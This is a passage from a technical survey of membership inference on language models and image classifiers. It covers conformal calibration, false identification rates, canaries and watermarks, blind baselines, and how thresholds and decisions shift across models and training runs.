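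The cut-off adapts to the base rate, because a list with many members produces many small p-values, which allow a more lenient cut-off. If the list contains no members, every named text is an error, so the guarantee means the auditor names one or more texts at most 10% of the time. With a fixed cut-off of 0.05, an auditor would wrongly name about 50 of 1,000 non-members.

The FIR is an average over many possible lists, so a particular list can have a larger share of errors. A reader also can't tell from the FIR which of the five texts is most likely to be the mistake.

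Testing a long list of texts requires a large calibration set. With 99 calibration texts, no p-value can be below 0.01. If the auditor tests 1,000 texts at a target of 10%, the limit reaches 0.01 only at rank 100, so the auditor must name either at least 100 texts or none. The auditor needs 9,999 calibration texts to be able to name just one text out of 1,000.

### Provable Training Data Identification

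The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is stricter than it needs to be when the list contains many members. It limits the FIR to the target multiplied by the share of non-members, so if half the texts are members, a 10% target gives an FIR of at most 5%. Liu and colleagues use this slack in Provable Training Data Identification (PTDI, ICML 2026). They estimate the share of members from the p-values and multiply every p-value by one minus the estimate. In the example, an estimate of 50% halves all the p-values, so the auditor can name five texts instead of two at a 5% target.

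Liu and colleagues estimate the member share from the density of p-values close to 1, as described earlier. They average the p-values with weights that rise steeply towards 1, once over a narrow range and once over a wider one, and combine the two results so that the main error cancels. On one set of arXiv papers with a true member share of 10%, the estimate was typically off by about 13 percentage points. If an auditor estimates 25% when the truth is 10%, the bound on the FIR rises from 10% to about 12%. The proof for PTDI covers only the limit of a very long list, while the unscaled procedure has a guarantee for lists of any length.

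On the WikiMIA benchmark, with Pythia-1.4B as the target model and a target FIR of 5%, PTDI's FIR averaged 4.94%. An earlier method by Hu and colleagues, which compares each text with synthetic copies, had an FIR of 13.11%. Both methods used the same score, which requires access to the model's gradients.

Scaling also increased *power*, the share of tested members that the auditor identifies. The table shows the power for GPT-NeoX-20B on WikiMIA, with Min-K% Prob as the score.

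| Target FIR | Power without scaling | Power with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 28.7% |
| 30% | 20.8% | 53.3% |
| 50% | 51.8% | 86.2% |

The last row is less impressive than it looks because only about 46% of the tested texts were non-members. An auditor could have met a 50% target by labelling every text a member without looking at the model. At a target of 10%, which is still lenient for an accusation, the auditor would find about 27 of the 460 members.

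Power is so low because the scores of single texts overlap heavily. In the earlier example with two normal distributions and an AUC of 0.69, suppose half of the texts on a long list are members. Even with a perfect estimate of that share, a 10% limit on the FIR requires a threshold of about 3.2, and only 0.6% of members score above it. Combining evidence helps far more than scaling does. If each item on the list is a book with 16 independent chapter scores, the auditor can find about 94% of the member books under the same limit.

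### Books, image classifiers and clean benchmarks

Niu and colleagues combine evidence in this way for long documents. They assume that traces of training may be concentrated in a few passages, so they don't average the scores directly. They compute a p-value for each passage against passages from known non-members, convert it to cot(πp), and average the results over the document. This conversion gives 0 for a p-value of 0.5 and about 318 for a p-value of 0.001. If one passage has a p-value of 0.001 and the other 15 have 0.5, the average is about 20. A plain average of 1 − p would be 0.53, close to the 0.50 for a document whose passages all have p-values of 0.5. They then rank each document's average among those of known non-member documents to get a p-value for the document, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to these p-values.

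This method computes passage scores with a regression that needs some documents known to be members. Niu and colleagues suggest that the developer might give an auditor these membership labels, which is plausible in a cooperative audit but not in a lawsuit.

In *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (ICCV 2025), Zhao, Qian and colleagues apply the method to image classifiers. "False discovery rate" is the general statistical term for what Liu and colleagues call the FIR. Zhao and colleagues compute an adjusted p-value for each image, the lowest target at which the image would appear on the list. In the ten-text example above, the five named texts have adjusted p-values of 0.05, 0.05, 0.067, 0.075 and 0.10. With LiRA as the underlying attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the measured false discovery rate was 14.5% at a target of 15%.

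In the main version of the method, the attacker trains surrogate models to produce the calibration scores, while the tested scores come from the target model. Even if the images are exchangeable, the scores are exchangeable only if the surrogates behave like the target, which is much easier to achieve for a model trained on CIFAR-10 than for a commercial language model.

*Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a benchmark question is contaminated and selects the questions for which the evidence contradicts this. An error is then a leaked question selected as clean. Calibration requires known members instead of known non-members.

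### A conformal threshold for extractable text

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a conformal threshold to decide whether a model that completes a passage word for word has memorised it or just predicted it well. The score is the probability that the model generates the exact continuation, and matched non-members show how high that probability can be without memorisation.

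They gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 passages from entries dated after its training cut-off, then checked whether the model's most likely continuation matched the original. The second column below is the FPR they could certify from the non-members.

| Length of the continuation | Members reproduced exactly | Certified FPR | FPR as a share of the member rate |
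|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

A study that tested only members would have counted all of the 7.54% as memorisation. The one supposed non-member that the model reproduced at 50 tokens was actually in the training data, so the last row overstates the errors.

When exact probabilities were used instead of matches, the threshold depended strongly on the length of the continuation, at 0.95 for 10 tokens and about nine in a million for 50 tokens. A long exact match is so unlikely by chance that even a small probability of one is evidence of memorisation. At an FPR of about 0.1%, the model had memorised an estimated 1.06% of the short continuations and 2.64% of the long ones, after subtracting the FPR.

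To measure memorisation of whole books, Cooper and colleagues matched each book in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a later book by the same author. They set each threshold at the highest probability that the model gave to any 50-token passage of the later book. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, so the model would never output most of the memorised text in practice. An attacker could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim within 100,000 attempts.

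The comparison between two books has no certified FPR because its threshold is the maximum over one book. The Wikipedia test has a certified FPR, but it applies to each passage separately and does not limit the FIR of a list. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

### The objection that the FPR of a claim is unknowable

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that no attack of this kind can convince a judge that a commercial model trained on a particular text. An accuser has to show that the model's behaviour would be very unlikely if the developer had left the text out. The relevant error rate is therefore

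FPR = probability, over models trained without the text x, that the attack answers "member" for x

To measure this rate, the accuser would have to train many models on the developer's data without the disputed text. Outsiders do not know what that data is or how the developer trained the model, and even if they did, repeating the training would be too expensive.

An attack's false positive rate (FPR) measured on other non-members can differ from its true FPR for a particular text x. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model that did not train on x has a loss of 0 or 1 on x with equal probability, depending on chance events in training. Its loss on every other non-member is 1. An attack that answers "member" when the loss is below 0.5 makes no errors on the other non-members, so its measured FPR is zero, but its true FPR for x is 50%.

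Researchers have used texts published after the training cut-off as non-members, but these differ from the disputed text in date, topics and style. Limiting the comparison to texts from just before and just after the cut-off reduces this difference, though the accuser can then only test texts from that narrow window. Some texts from just before the cut-off may not be members, because the developer may have collected their source a year before the official cut-off. Developers also sometimes add later data, so some texts from after the cut-off may be members.

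An author could instead compare a published work with unpublished drafts of it. But drafts are usually less polished, and publication changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, and that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". Even a model trained without any excerpts of the books would assign the published name a higher probability, because it would have trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter.

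Measurements in Nik Khah's *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) support the concern about drafts. Khah used a search index that counts exact copies of a sentence in the public training data of the OLMo-2 and Pythia models. He made non-members by changing one word in sentences from classic novels, such as "house" to "cottage", and checked that the new sentences did not occur in the corpus. The model gave the original a lower loss than the edited version in more than 90% of 92 pairs, and the difference made each token about 1.5 times as probable on average. The difference was about the same for sentences that occurred once in the corpus and sentences that occurred a hundred times. It therefore seems to reflect how well the author chose the word, so an accuser who calibrated on edited versions would mistake good writing for membership.

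### Evidence with a known false positive rate

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem. The simplest is a *canary*, a random string that the owner hides in a page before publishing it. Suppose a publisher draws one string at random from a list of 1,000 and puts it in the page's code, where human readers won't see it. Later, the publisher ranks all 1,000 strings by the target model's loss. If the model did not train on the published string, that string is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it has the lowest loss is 1 in 1,000. More generally, the FPR of the rule "the published string is among the k lowest" is at most k divided by the number of strings.

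The proof needs no retraining, because for any fixed model at most k strings can be among the k lowest. But it requires that the string be chosen truly at random and have no influence on the rest of the web. A meaningless string in hidden code meets both conditions much better than a chapter of a novel does.

An owner can also *watermark* the text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the owner writes or rewrites the text so it contains slightly more green words than chance would produce. A model trained on enough of this text will also produce more green words, and a standard test can measure how unlikely the excess would be by chance. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected the signal when as little as 5% of the training text carried the watermark. A single publisher supplies far less than 5% of a web-scale corpus, so watermarking is more realistic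 for detecting fine-tuning on a proprietary dataset.

The remaining option is *extraction*, where the model reproduces a long passage from a short prompt. If many other continuations were equally plausible, the chance of producing the right one without training on it is roughly

FPR ≈ number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

If there were just two equally plausible choices at each of 50 tokens, there would be about 10¹⁵ continuations, and 1,000 prompts would give an FPR of about one in a trillion. Nobody can count the plausible continuations of a real passage exactly, and the formula fails for stock phrases and lists. Cooper and colleagues' matched comparison can check such a claim by measurement. Extraction also cannot show whether the developer copied the passage from the author's website or from someone else's quotation of it.

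The owner must add canaries and watermarks before the developer collects the data, so they can't help an author whose book is already in circulation. Extraction works only for texts that the model has memorised well, so none of the three methods is available for most works.

### Whether a list needs less proof

Liu and colleagues accept that a rigorous test of a single text is infeasible for large models. They argue that a guarantee about a whole list of texts has weaker requirements, because it does not need any models trained without the disputed texts.

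The reply is partly right. The definition that Zhang and colleagues use holds the text fixed and treats the training run as random, whereas the conformal guarantee holds the model fixed and treats the texts as random. Under the conformal guarantee, a model that behaves oddly on one text in 1,000 will cause an error for only about one randomly chosen non-member in 1,000, and Zhang and colleagues point out that their ranking test solves the problem in the same way. But this advantage comes from treating the texts as random draws, and the p-value of a single text has it too. Making a list adds control over the share of wrong names, but it does not strengthen the evidence about any one author's book.

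The guarantee still requires the calibration texts to resemble the tested non-members. Liu and colleagues state this limitation and suggest that weighting the p-values might correct for differences. Niu and colleagues prove a limit on how much a mismatch can weaken the guarantee. If the actual distribution of all the scores and an ideal, exchangeable one differ by at most δ in the probability of any event, the bound on the FIR rises by at most δ.

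This bound is useful only for very small mismatches, because δ refers to all the scores together and grows with their number. With 1,000 calibration texts and 1,000 tested non-members, all with independent, normally distributed scores, δ is about 0.4 if the tested ones score just 0.05 standard deviations higher. The guaranteed limit on the FIR then rises from 10% to about 50%. The actual FIR may be much lower, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

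Combining evidence from many passages strengthens the signal, but it also makes any mismatch with the calibration data worse. In the example of books with 16 chapters, suppose each chapter of the tested non-member books scores 0.2 standard deviations higher than the calibration chapters, perhaps because the books are better known. The difference for a whole book is then 0.8 standard deviations. With the same threshold as before, about 26% of the named books would be non-members, although the target was 10%.

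### Classifiers that never query the model

Benchmarks with a date split show how large such mismatches can be. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to tell members from non-members in eight published test sets without using the target model. All three also co-wrote the paper that argues against membership inference as proof. For some test sets they extracted dates from the text, and for others they trained a simple classifier on the words or searched for words that occur mostly in members. The table compares these "blind" methods with the best published attacks on seven text test sets.

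| Test set | Measure | Best attack on a model | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA, excerpts from books | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Wikipedia, before and after the Pile's cut-off | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| arXiv, before and after the Pile's cut-off | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one later month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
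| arXiv, February against March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On the eighth set, of image captions, the blind method had a TPR of 8.9% and the best attack 2.5%. On WikiMIA, checking whether a page mentions a date after 2022 gave a TPR of 52.3%. Text differed even across a one-month gap, as papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a marker used in submissions to a conference that month.

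These results show that the benchmarks do not separate detecting membership from detecting dates, though the published attacks may still detect something about membership. Duan and colleagues independently found that attacks on the Pythia models appeared to perform better the further apart in time the members and non-members were.

The finding also changes how to read PTDI's results on WikiMIA. Liu and colleagues split the benchmark's non-members at random into a calibration half and a test half, so the halves matched by construction and the FIR stayed near its target. A blind classifier, which uses no information about the model, would have passed the same test. With a TPR of 94.7% and an FPR of 5%, it would label about 436 of the 460 members and 20 of the 398 non-members as members, for an FIR of 4.4%.

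In a real dispute, the tested texts are usually old, whether or not the developer used them. If a list contained 1,000 Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and the developer had used half of them, the blind classifier would label about 95% of each half as members, so about half of the pages it labeled as members would be non-members. An attack whose score partly reflects a text's age has the same problem to a lesser degree. To rule out this problem, an auditor needs calibration texts that are as old as the disputed ones and that the developer certainly did not use. Such texts are rare because old public texts are the most likely to be in the training data.

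Better matching can remove most of the confusion when the training data is public, but it also lowers the scores. The best AUC in *OLMo-Detect*, 0.68, comes from such a test. Shi and colleagues match members and non-members on three properties and check every non-member against the training corpus. Curated mathematical text was much easier to detect than any other kind, so a calibration set with the wrong mix of subjects could also mislead an auditor.

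Nik Khah shows how much the choice of non-members can affect the AUC even when the members stay the same. For twelve famous lines, the loss of a small OLMo-2 model had an AUC of 0.83 against versions of such lines with a word or two changed, and 0.94 against newly written prose. With only twelve lines, the 95% interval for the lower figure runs from 0.65 to 0.98. For ordinary sentences from the middle of novels, the AUC was 0.60, and it did not rise as the number of copies in the corpus went from one to nearly 1,000. Lines with more copies than that are famous everywhere, so it is hard to separate the effect of training from the effect of fame.

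### Near-copies and poisoned training data

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often label a non-member as a member if it closely resembles a real member. They describe how a developer could challenge an auditor's evidence in court by showing how often the auditor's attack makes this mistake. They conclude that an attack can show that a model has memorised a group of similar records, but not which of them were in the training data.

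This may matter less for copyright than it seems, because a novelist has much the same complaint if the model trained on a slightly reformatted copy of the novel. Cooper and colleagues therefore count a passage as a member if the training data contains a version within a chosen number of token changes. This makes the evidence fit the copyright claim better, but it also makes non-members harder to find, because the auditor must rule out near-copies as well as exact ones. One of the later books they used as controls, a prequel to *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", so they had to remove the quotations first.

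Counting near-copies as members does not protect a membership test against deliberate manipulation. Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Really is a Member?* that, even under this looser definition, someone who can add texts to the training data can make a test give the wrong answer about a chosen text. Their additions made existing tests perform well below random guessing. They also proved a trade-off between a test's accuracy and its resistance to this kind of poisoning.

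A conformal p-value does not protect against poisoning aimed at one text. Its guarantee assumes that a non-member under test scores like the calibration texts, but such poisoning raises or lowers only the targeted text's score. Developers control their own training data and have an interest in hiding members. A rights holder could try to manufacture evidence by publishing many texts designed to raise a model's score on a work that the developer never used.

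## How well thresholds carry over to other models, domains and training runs

Even with well-matched calibration texts, an auditor sets a threshold for one model and one kind of text. It may give different error rates on a larger model, on computer code instead of court rulings, or on the same model after the developer retrains it. Researchers have measured how language models' thresholds shift with model size and kind of text, but the evidence on thresholds taken from other models comes mainly from classifiers.

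### Larger models and other kinds of text

Chen, Han and Miyao (2025), in *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, compared eleven attacks on Pythia and OLMo models. They took members from the training part of the Pile and non-members from its test part, separately for domains such as court opinions, code and medical abstracts. Within each domain they varied the length of the texts and whether the texts were complete or cut short. They ran 4,860 experiments per attack on six Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using three random samples of texts. They ran another 900 on OLMo models of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

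In each experiment, they chose a threshold on four fifths of the texts. An earlier version of the study, which Chen, Han and Miyao (2024) posted the year before, gives the rule. The threshold is the one with the highest

geometric mean = √(TPR × (1 − FPR))

Like Youden's index, this rule treats both kinds of error alike. In the example with two normal distributions, it also picks 0.35, where the geometric mean is 0.64 and the FPR is 36%. At an FPR of 1%, the geometric mean is 0.23, so the rule does not pick the strict thresholds an accusation requires. Chen and colleagues note that another rule might have given different results.

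The chosen thresholds differed between domains, between samples from the same domain, and between model sizes. For scores based on probabilities, the threshold changes with model size because a larger model predicts nearly all text better, which lowers the losses of both members and non-members. In this invented example, the losses have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the attacker answers "member" when the loss is below a threshold halfway between the average losses of members and non-members.

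| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of members | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Average loss of non-members | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AUC | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Threshold on the loss | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| FPR and TPR with the model's own threshold | 45% and 55% | 45% and 55% |
| FPR and TPR with the other model's threshold | 8% and 13% | 87% and 92% |

The attack works equally well on the smaller and larger models, but a threshold set on the smaller one labels almost everything a member on the larger one. Hayes and colleagues saw this pattern when they followed three texts across models of different sizes, all trained on 8.3 million texts. As the models grew, the losses fell, but the distance between the "in" and "out" distributions hardly changed.

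The best threshold also varies by domain. Chen and colleagues found that the models' uncertainty at each step of generating text depended on the domain. Text from a domain that is harder to predict has lower log-probabilities, for members and non-members alike, which moves the best threshold.

Some of the variation within a domain is probably chance. Most AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.52, and when a score carries so little information, the TPR and FPR are nearly equal at every threshold. The geometric mean is then about 0.50 at the median score and 0.46 at the 30th percentile. The smallest experiments used only 80 members and 80 non-members to choose the threshold. At that sample size, chance alone moves the geometric mean by about 0.04, so the chosen threshold could land almost anywhere in the middle of the scores. But chance does not explain a steady shift with model size.

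The thresholds for SaMIA, which uses only generated text, shifted less with model size. In Chen and colleagues' version, a separate model rates how close each continuation is in meaning to the real ending, and that model and its scale stay the same whatever the size of the target. A larger target may write somewhat closer continuations, but its generally lower loss does not directly shift the score. Despite the more stable thresholds, SaMIA's AUC was only within the range of simple baselines, such as the plain loss, in most settings.

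Chen and colleagues suggest standardising a model's outputs before computing a score, so that thresholds depend less on the domain and the model. Min-K%++ already does this for each token, and they think this helps explain why the attack did relatively well on both model families. They propose standardisation for future work and did not show that it makes a threshold transferable.

The choice of attack does not carry over well either. On the Pythia models, Min-K%++ had an AUC above 0.55 in 410 of the 4,860 experiments, more than any other attack, but its best AUC was 0.63. ReCaLL, which measures how much a text's log-probability changes when a non-member passage is placed in front of it, passed 0.55 in only 127 experiments but reached 0.81 in one. An attacker who picks the method with the best published figure may be relying on a result from a setting unlike their own.

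### Thresholds borrowed from near-identical models

An attacker could try to avoid these shifts by taking the threshold from models as similar to the target as possible. Jebreel and colleagues tested this on classifiers of photographs, traffic signs and purchase records. For each type of classifier, they trained 256 models with the same recipe on random halves of one dataset. They treated each model in turn as the target, computed the threshold that gave the desired FPR on each of the other 255, and applied the median of those thresholds to the target. Using the median limits the effect of a few unusual models.

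They compared this with the common practice of setting the threshold on the target's own labelled data. At a nominal FPR of 0.001%, that practice gave an FPR of zero and a PPV of 100% at every base rate, but only because the test had so few non-members. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, so a target has at most about 30,000 non-members, and 0.001% of 30,000 is 0.3 of an image. The threshold must therefore lie above every non-member in the test.

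Jebreel and colleagues also varied how well the classifiers generalised. Their regularised models used standard techniques to reduce overfitting, such as randomly altering the training images and switching off some of the network's units during training. A third group used these techniques and started from a model already trained on a large image collection. The table shows the results for the online version of LiRA on CIFAR-10, with thresholds from the target's own data.

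| Training of the classifier | Accuracy on new images | Loss on new images divided by loss on training images | AUC | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 71 | 0.765 | 10.3% |
| Regularised | 94.1% | 1.9 | 0.658 | 2.7% |
| Regularised and pre-trained | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.566 | 0.5% |

Borrowing the threshold lowered the PPV only slightly for the ordinary classifiers, which fit their training images very closely, but much more for the regularised ones. At the nominal FPR of 0.001%, the actual FPR on the regularised CIFAR-10 models averaged 0.033%, with a standard deviation of 0.466%. Their PPV averaged 91% at a base rate of 10% and 67% at a base rate of 1%. For regularised models that were also pre-trained, the PPV averaged 71% at a base rate of 10% and varied widely between targets.

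The large standard deviation shows that the failures were very uneven. An FPR cannot be negative, so 256 of them can have a standard deviation 14 times their mean only if one model accounts for most of the total. The mean and standard deviation together imply that the borrowed threshold was far too lenient for at least one classifier, whose FPR was above 6%, more than 6,000 times the nominal rate. It was somewhat too lenient for most of the other 255, whose FPRs averaged less than 0.01%.

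An attacker with one target would not see this failure in the reference models but could detect it with known non-members, since an FPR of 6% would produce about 60 false positives among 1,000 of them. That sample would be too small to reveal the smaller errors, because confirming an FPR of 0.001% takes about 300,000 non-members.

Jebreel and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the similar scores that members and non-members get when a model generalises well. The few extreme scores that set a strict threshold then depend on chance in each training run. In LiRA, using one variance for all examples instead of estimating one for each often lowered the FPR and made the PPV less variable.

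Applying this result to language models is an inference. The regularised classifiers' AUC of 0.658 is in the range that Hayes and colleagues found for language models after one pass over the data, so the overlap between member and non-member scores is comparable. An outsider would also be borrowing a threshold from models much less similar to the target. Jebreel and colleagues cite earlier work in which thresholds from reference models transferred poorly between datasets and between model designs. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Hayes and colleagues measured the FPR that a borrowed threshold gives on a language model, so the classifier figures are not estimates for language models.

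### Lists that change and rankings that change less

A developer might also use the records flagged at a strict threshold to decide whose data needs extra protection. Jebreel and colleagues repeated the whole procedure several times, with new random halves of the data, new starting weights and a new order of the training examples. At extremely low FPRs, the set of flagged records changed greatly from one repetition to the next.

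Jebreel and colleagues also report an earlier comparison of six attacks, including LiRA, at an FPR of 0.1%. It measured the agreement between two lists by their Jaccard similarity, the number of records on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The similarity was below 0.4 for every attack except a threshold on the plain loss. At a similarity of 0.4, two lists of 100 records share 57. The plain loss was consistent because it involves no reference models or other random choices, but it does no better than guessing at that FPR, so its consistency is of little use.

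Rankings of records were more stable than lists. Jebreel and colleagues ranked records by the difference between each record's median log-likelihood ratio on models trained on it and on models not trained on it. A small change in this score moves a record a few places in a ranking but can remove it from a list. The very top of the ranking was still unstable across repetitions. This comparison, too, covers only classifiers.

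### One language model trained 127 times

Hayes and colleagues tested how stable individual membership decisions are for language models. They trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same 524,288 texts. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the order in which the model processes the texts. They ran LiRA on every copy with the same 128 reference models and set each copy's threshold on its own non-members to give a fixed FPR.

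The overall results were very stable, with an AUC of 0.752 ± 0.007. To see whether the answers for single texts were equally stable, Hayes and colleagues computed the *flip rate*, the chance that two randomly chosen copies give different answers for the same text. If the attack labels the text a member on a share θ of the copies,

flip rate = 2 × θ × (1 − θ)

A text that gets the same answer from every copy has a flip rate of 0. The flip rate is 0.18 if 90% of the copies answer "member", and it reaches its maximum of 0.5 if half do. Hayes and colleagues call an answer a coin flip if a statistical test at the 5% level cannot distinguish θ from one half. With 127 copies, this means between 52 and 75 of them answer "member".

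The table shows how often this happened. The last two columns split the correct "member" answers on an average copy. A flip rate of at least 0.4 means that between 28% and 72% of the copies give the answer "member".

| FPR | TPR, with standard deviation over the copies | Members whose answer is a coin flip | Correct "member" answers that are coin flips | Correct "member" answers with a flip rate of at least 0.4 |
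|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.9% ± 0.3% | 0.05% | 2.8% | 10.9% |
| 0.01% | 2.7% ± 0.5% | 0.3% | 5.8% | 21.6% |
| 0.1% | 7.3% ± 0.9% | 2.4% | 15.4% | 42.2% |
| 1% | 18.1% ± 1.3% | 12.6% | 33.5% | 67.8% |
| 5% | 33.3% ± 1.4% | 27.5% | 40.9% | 80.6% |
| 10% | 43.5% ± 1.4% | 33.4% | 38.6% | 81.5% |

At an FPR of 1%, the attack found about 18% of the members on each copy, but they were largely different members each time. About two thirds of its correct answers were for texts that it would often miss on another copy.

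Stable decisions were not always correct. At the same FPR, 35% of members had a flip rate below 0.1, and the other columns imply that the attack missed at least four fifths of these on nearly every copy.

Hayes and colleagues also estimated that leaving out the correct answers that were coin flips reduced the AUC from 0.752 to 0.693. It reduced the average TPR over FPRs between 0.01% and 10% from 31% to 19%.

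The attack had a lower AUC (0.706) on a model of 140 million parameters, with 125 copies trained on the same amount of text. At an FPR of 1%, 5.0% of this model's members had coin-flip answers, against 12.6% for the larger model. A weaker attack can therefore look more stable, because there are more members that it misses every time.

In ordinary training, the 302-million-parameter model would see about 15 million texts, nearly 30 times as many as in the experiment, and LiRA's AUC is then 0.689. Many answers would probably still flip, but the experiment does not show how many.

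### Why the answers flip

A text's label can change from one training run to another if its score varies by more than its distance from the threshold. Members' scores vary partly because the seed changes the order in which the model processes texts, and those processed late in training are easier to identify as members.

The running example shows why the share of coin flips depends on the FPR. Suppose members' scores still have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 1, and a quarter of the variance comes from differences between training runs. Each member's score then has a standard deviation of 0.5 across runs around its own average. A member has a coin-flip answer if its average score is within about 0.12 of the threshold. At an FPR of 1%, few members score that high, so only about 2% are this close to the threshold. At 5%, the threshold is lower and more members score near it, so the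 share is about 6%. At the most accurate threshold, 0.35, it is about 10%. The shares in the experiment were higher, but they also rose with the FPR at first. They fell to 4.6% at an FPR of 50%, because most members scored well above the threshold.

Non-members flipped far less often than members. At an FPR of 1%, only 0.04% of non-members had a flip rate of at least 0.4, compared with 29% of members. Hayes and colleagues set each copy's threshold on its non-members, so the threshold moves with the non-members' scores when these shift as a group, but it does not adjust to shifts in the members' scores. Changing the order of the training data also mainly affects the texts in that data.

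A strict threshold is also unstable because very few non-members determine it. With 524,288 non-members, an FPR of 0.001% allows five false positives. The TPR at that level varied by about a third of its value between copies, compared with about 7% at an FPR of 1%. In Jebreel and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, thresholds varied much more at an FPR of 0.001%, which allowed less than one false positive, than at 0.1%.

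Hayes and colleagues seem to report the opposite, since their thresholds varied least at the lowest FPRs. The difference may come from the units of their score, which they describe as a posterior probability. A probability cannot exceed 1, so strict thresholds crowd together just below 1. Posteriors of 0.990 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, but with equal prior odds they correspond to likelihood ratios of 99 and 999.

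### What an unstable answer is worth as evidence

Hayes and colleagues conclude that a "member" answer with a flip rate near 0.5 has "about the same evidential weight as a coin toss". This holds for whether the attack would give the same answer if the developer trained the model again, but not necessarily for whether this particular model trained on the text, which is the question a publisher usually asks.

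The weight of a "member" answer depends on how often the attack would give it if the text had been left out of training. Suppose the attack labels a text a member on half of the models that trained on it and on 1% of the models that did not. A "member" answer then has a likelihood ratio of 50, which is strong evidence that the text was used. A "non-member" answer has a ratio of 0.5/0.99, or about one half, which is very weak evidence that it was not. In this case, the variation in answers between models trained on the text makes the attack miss members but does not make its "member" answers unreliable.

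The experiment cannot show whether the 1% in this example is realistic for a given text, because all 127 copies were trained on the same data. Measuring it would take many models trained without the text, which Zhang and colleagues consider impossible for commercial systems. Among other texts, though, at an FPR of 1%, many members and almost no non-members were flagged on about half of the copies. An auditor who could retrain the model and saw a text flagged on half of the copies would therefore have good reason to believe it was a member.

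Instability across training runs does more harm when a developer uses membership predictions to choose which records to protect. A list made from one run misses many records that would be exposed in the next, which may be the run the developer releases.

### Reporting scores and averaging over runs

Unlike a hard label, a score shows how close an answer was to flipping. In the running example, a member that scores 2.4 only just passes the threshold for an FPR of 1%. If the developer trained the model again, the attack would identify that member again only about 30% of the time, compared with about 97% for a member that scores 4.5. The 30% figure is below one half because a member that barely passes the threshold probably scored above its average over many runs. An auditor who publishes the scores and the threshold lets readers see which answers are borderline. The scores still come from one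 run, so publishing them does not remove the variation between runs.

A developer who can train several copies of a model can average each text's score over them. In the example, averaging over four runs halves the variation between runs. If non-members' scores vary between runs as much as members' scores do, the AUC rises only from 0.69 to 0.71, because most of the overlap between members and non-members comes from differences between texts that persist across runs. The main benefit of averaging is that the answers become more repeatable.

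The average measures how exposed a text is under a given training recipe, which a developer needs to know before releasing a model, whereas a publisher wants to know about the one model that the developer released. For a privacy audit, it would be useful to report the share of runs in which the attack flags each text, in addition to the average TPR and its standard deviation.

An outsider has only the released model, but can average scores over passages instead of over training runs. The chapters of a book probably enter training at different points, so a chapter the model processed late can offset one it processed early and partly forgot. This works only if the threshold for the whole book comes from similar books scored on the same model.
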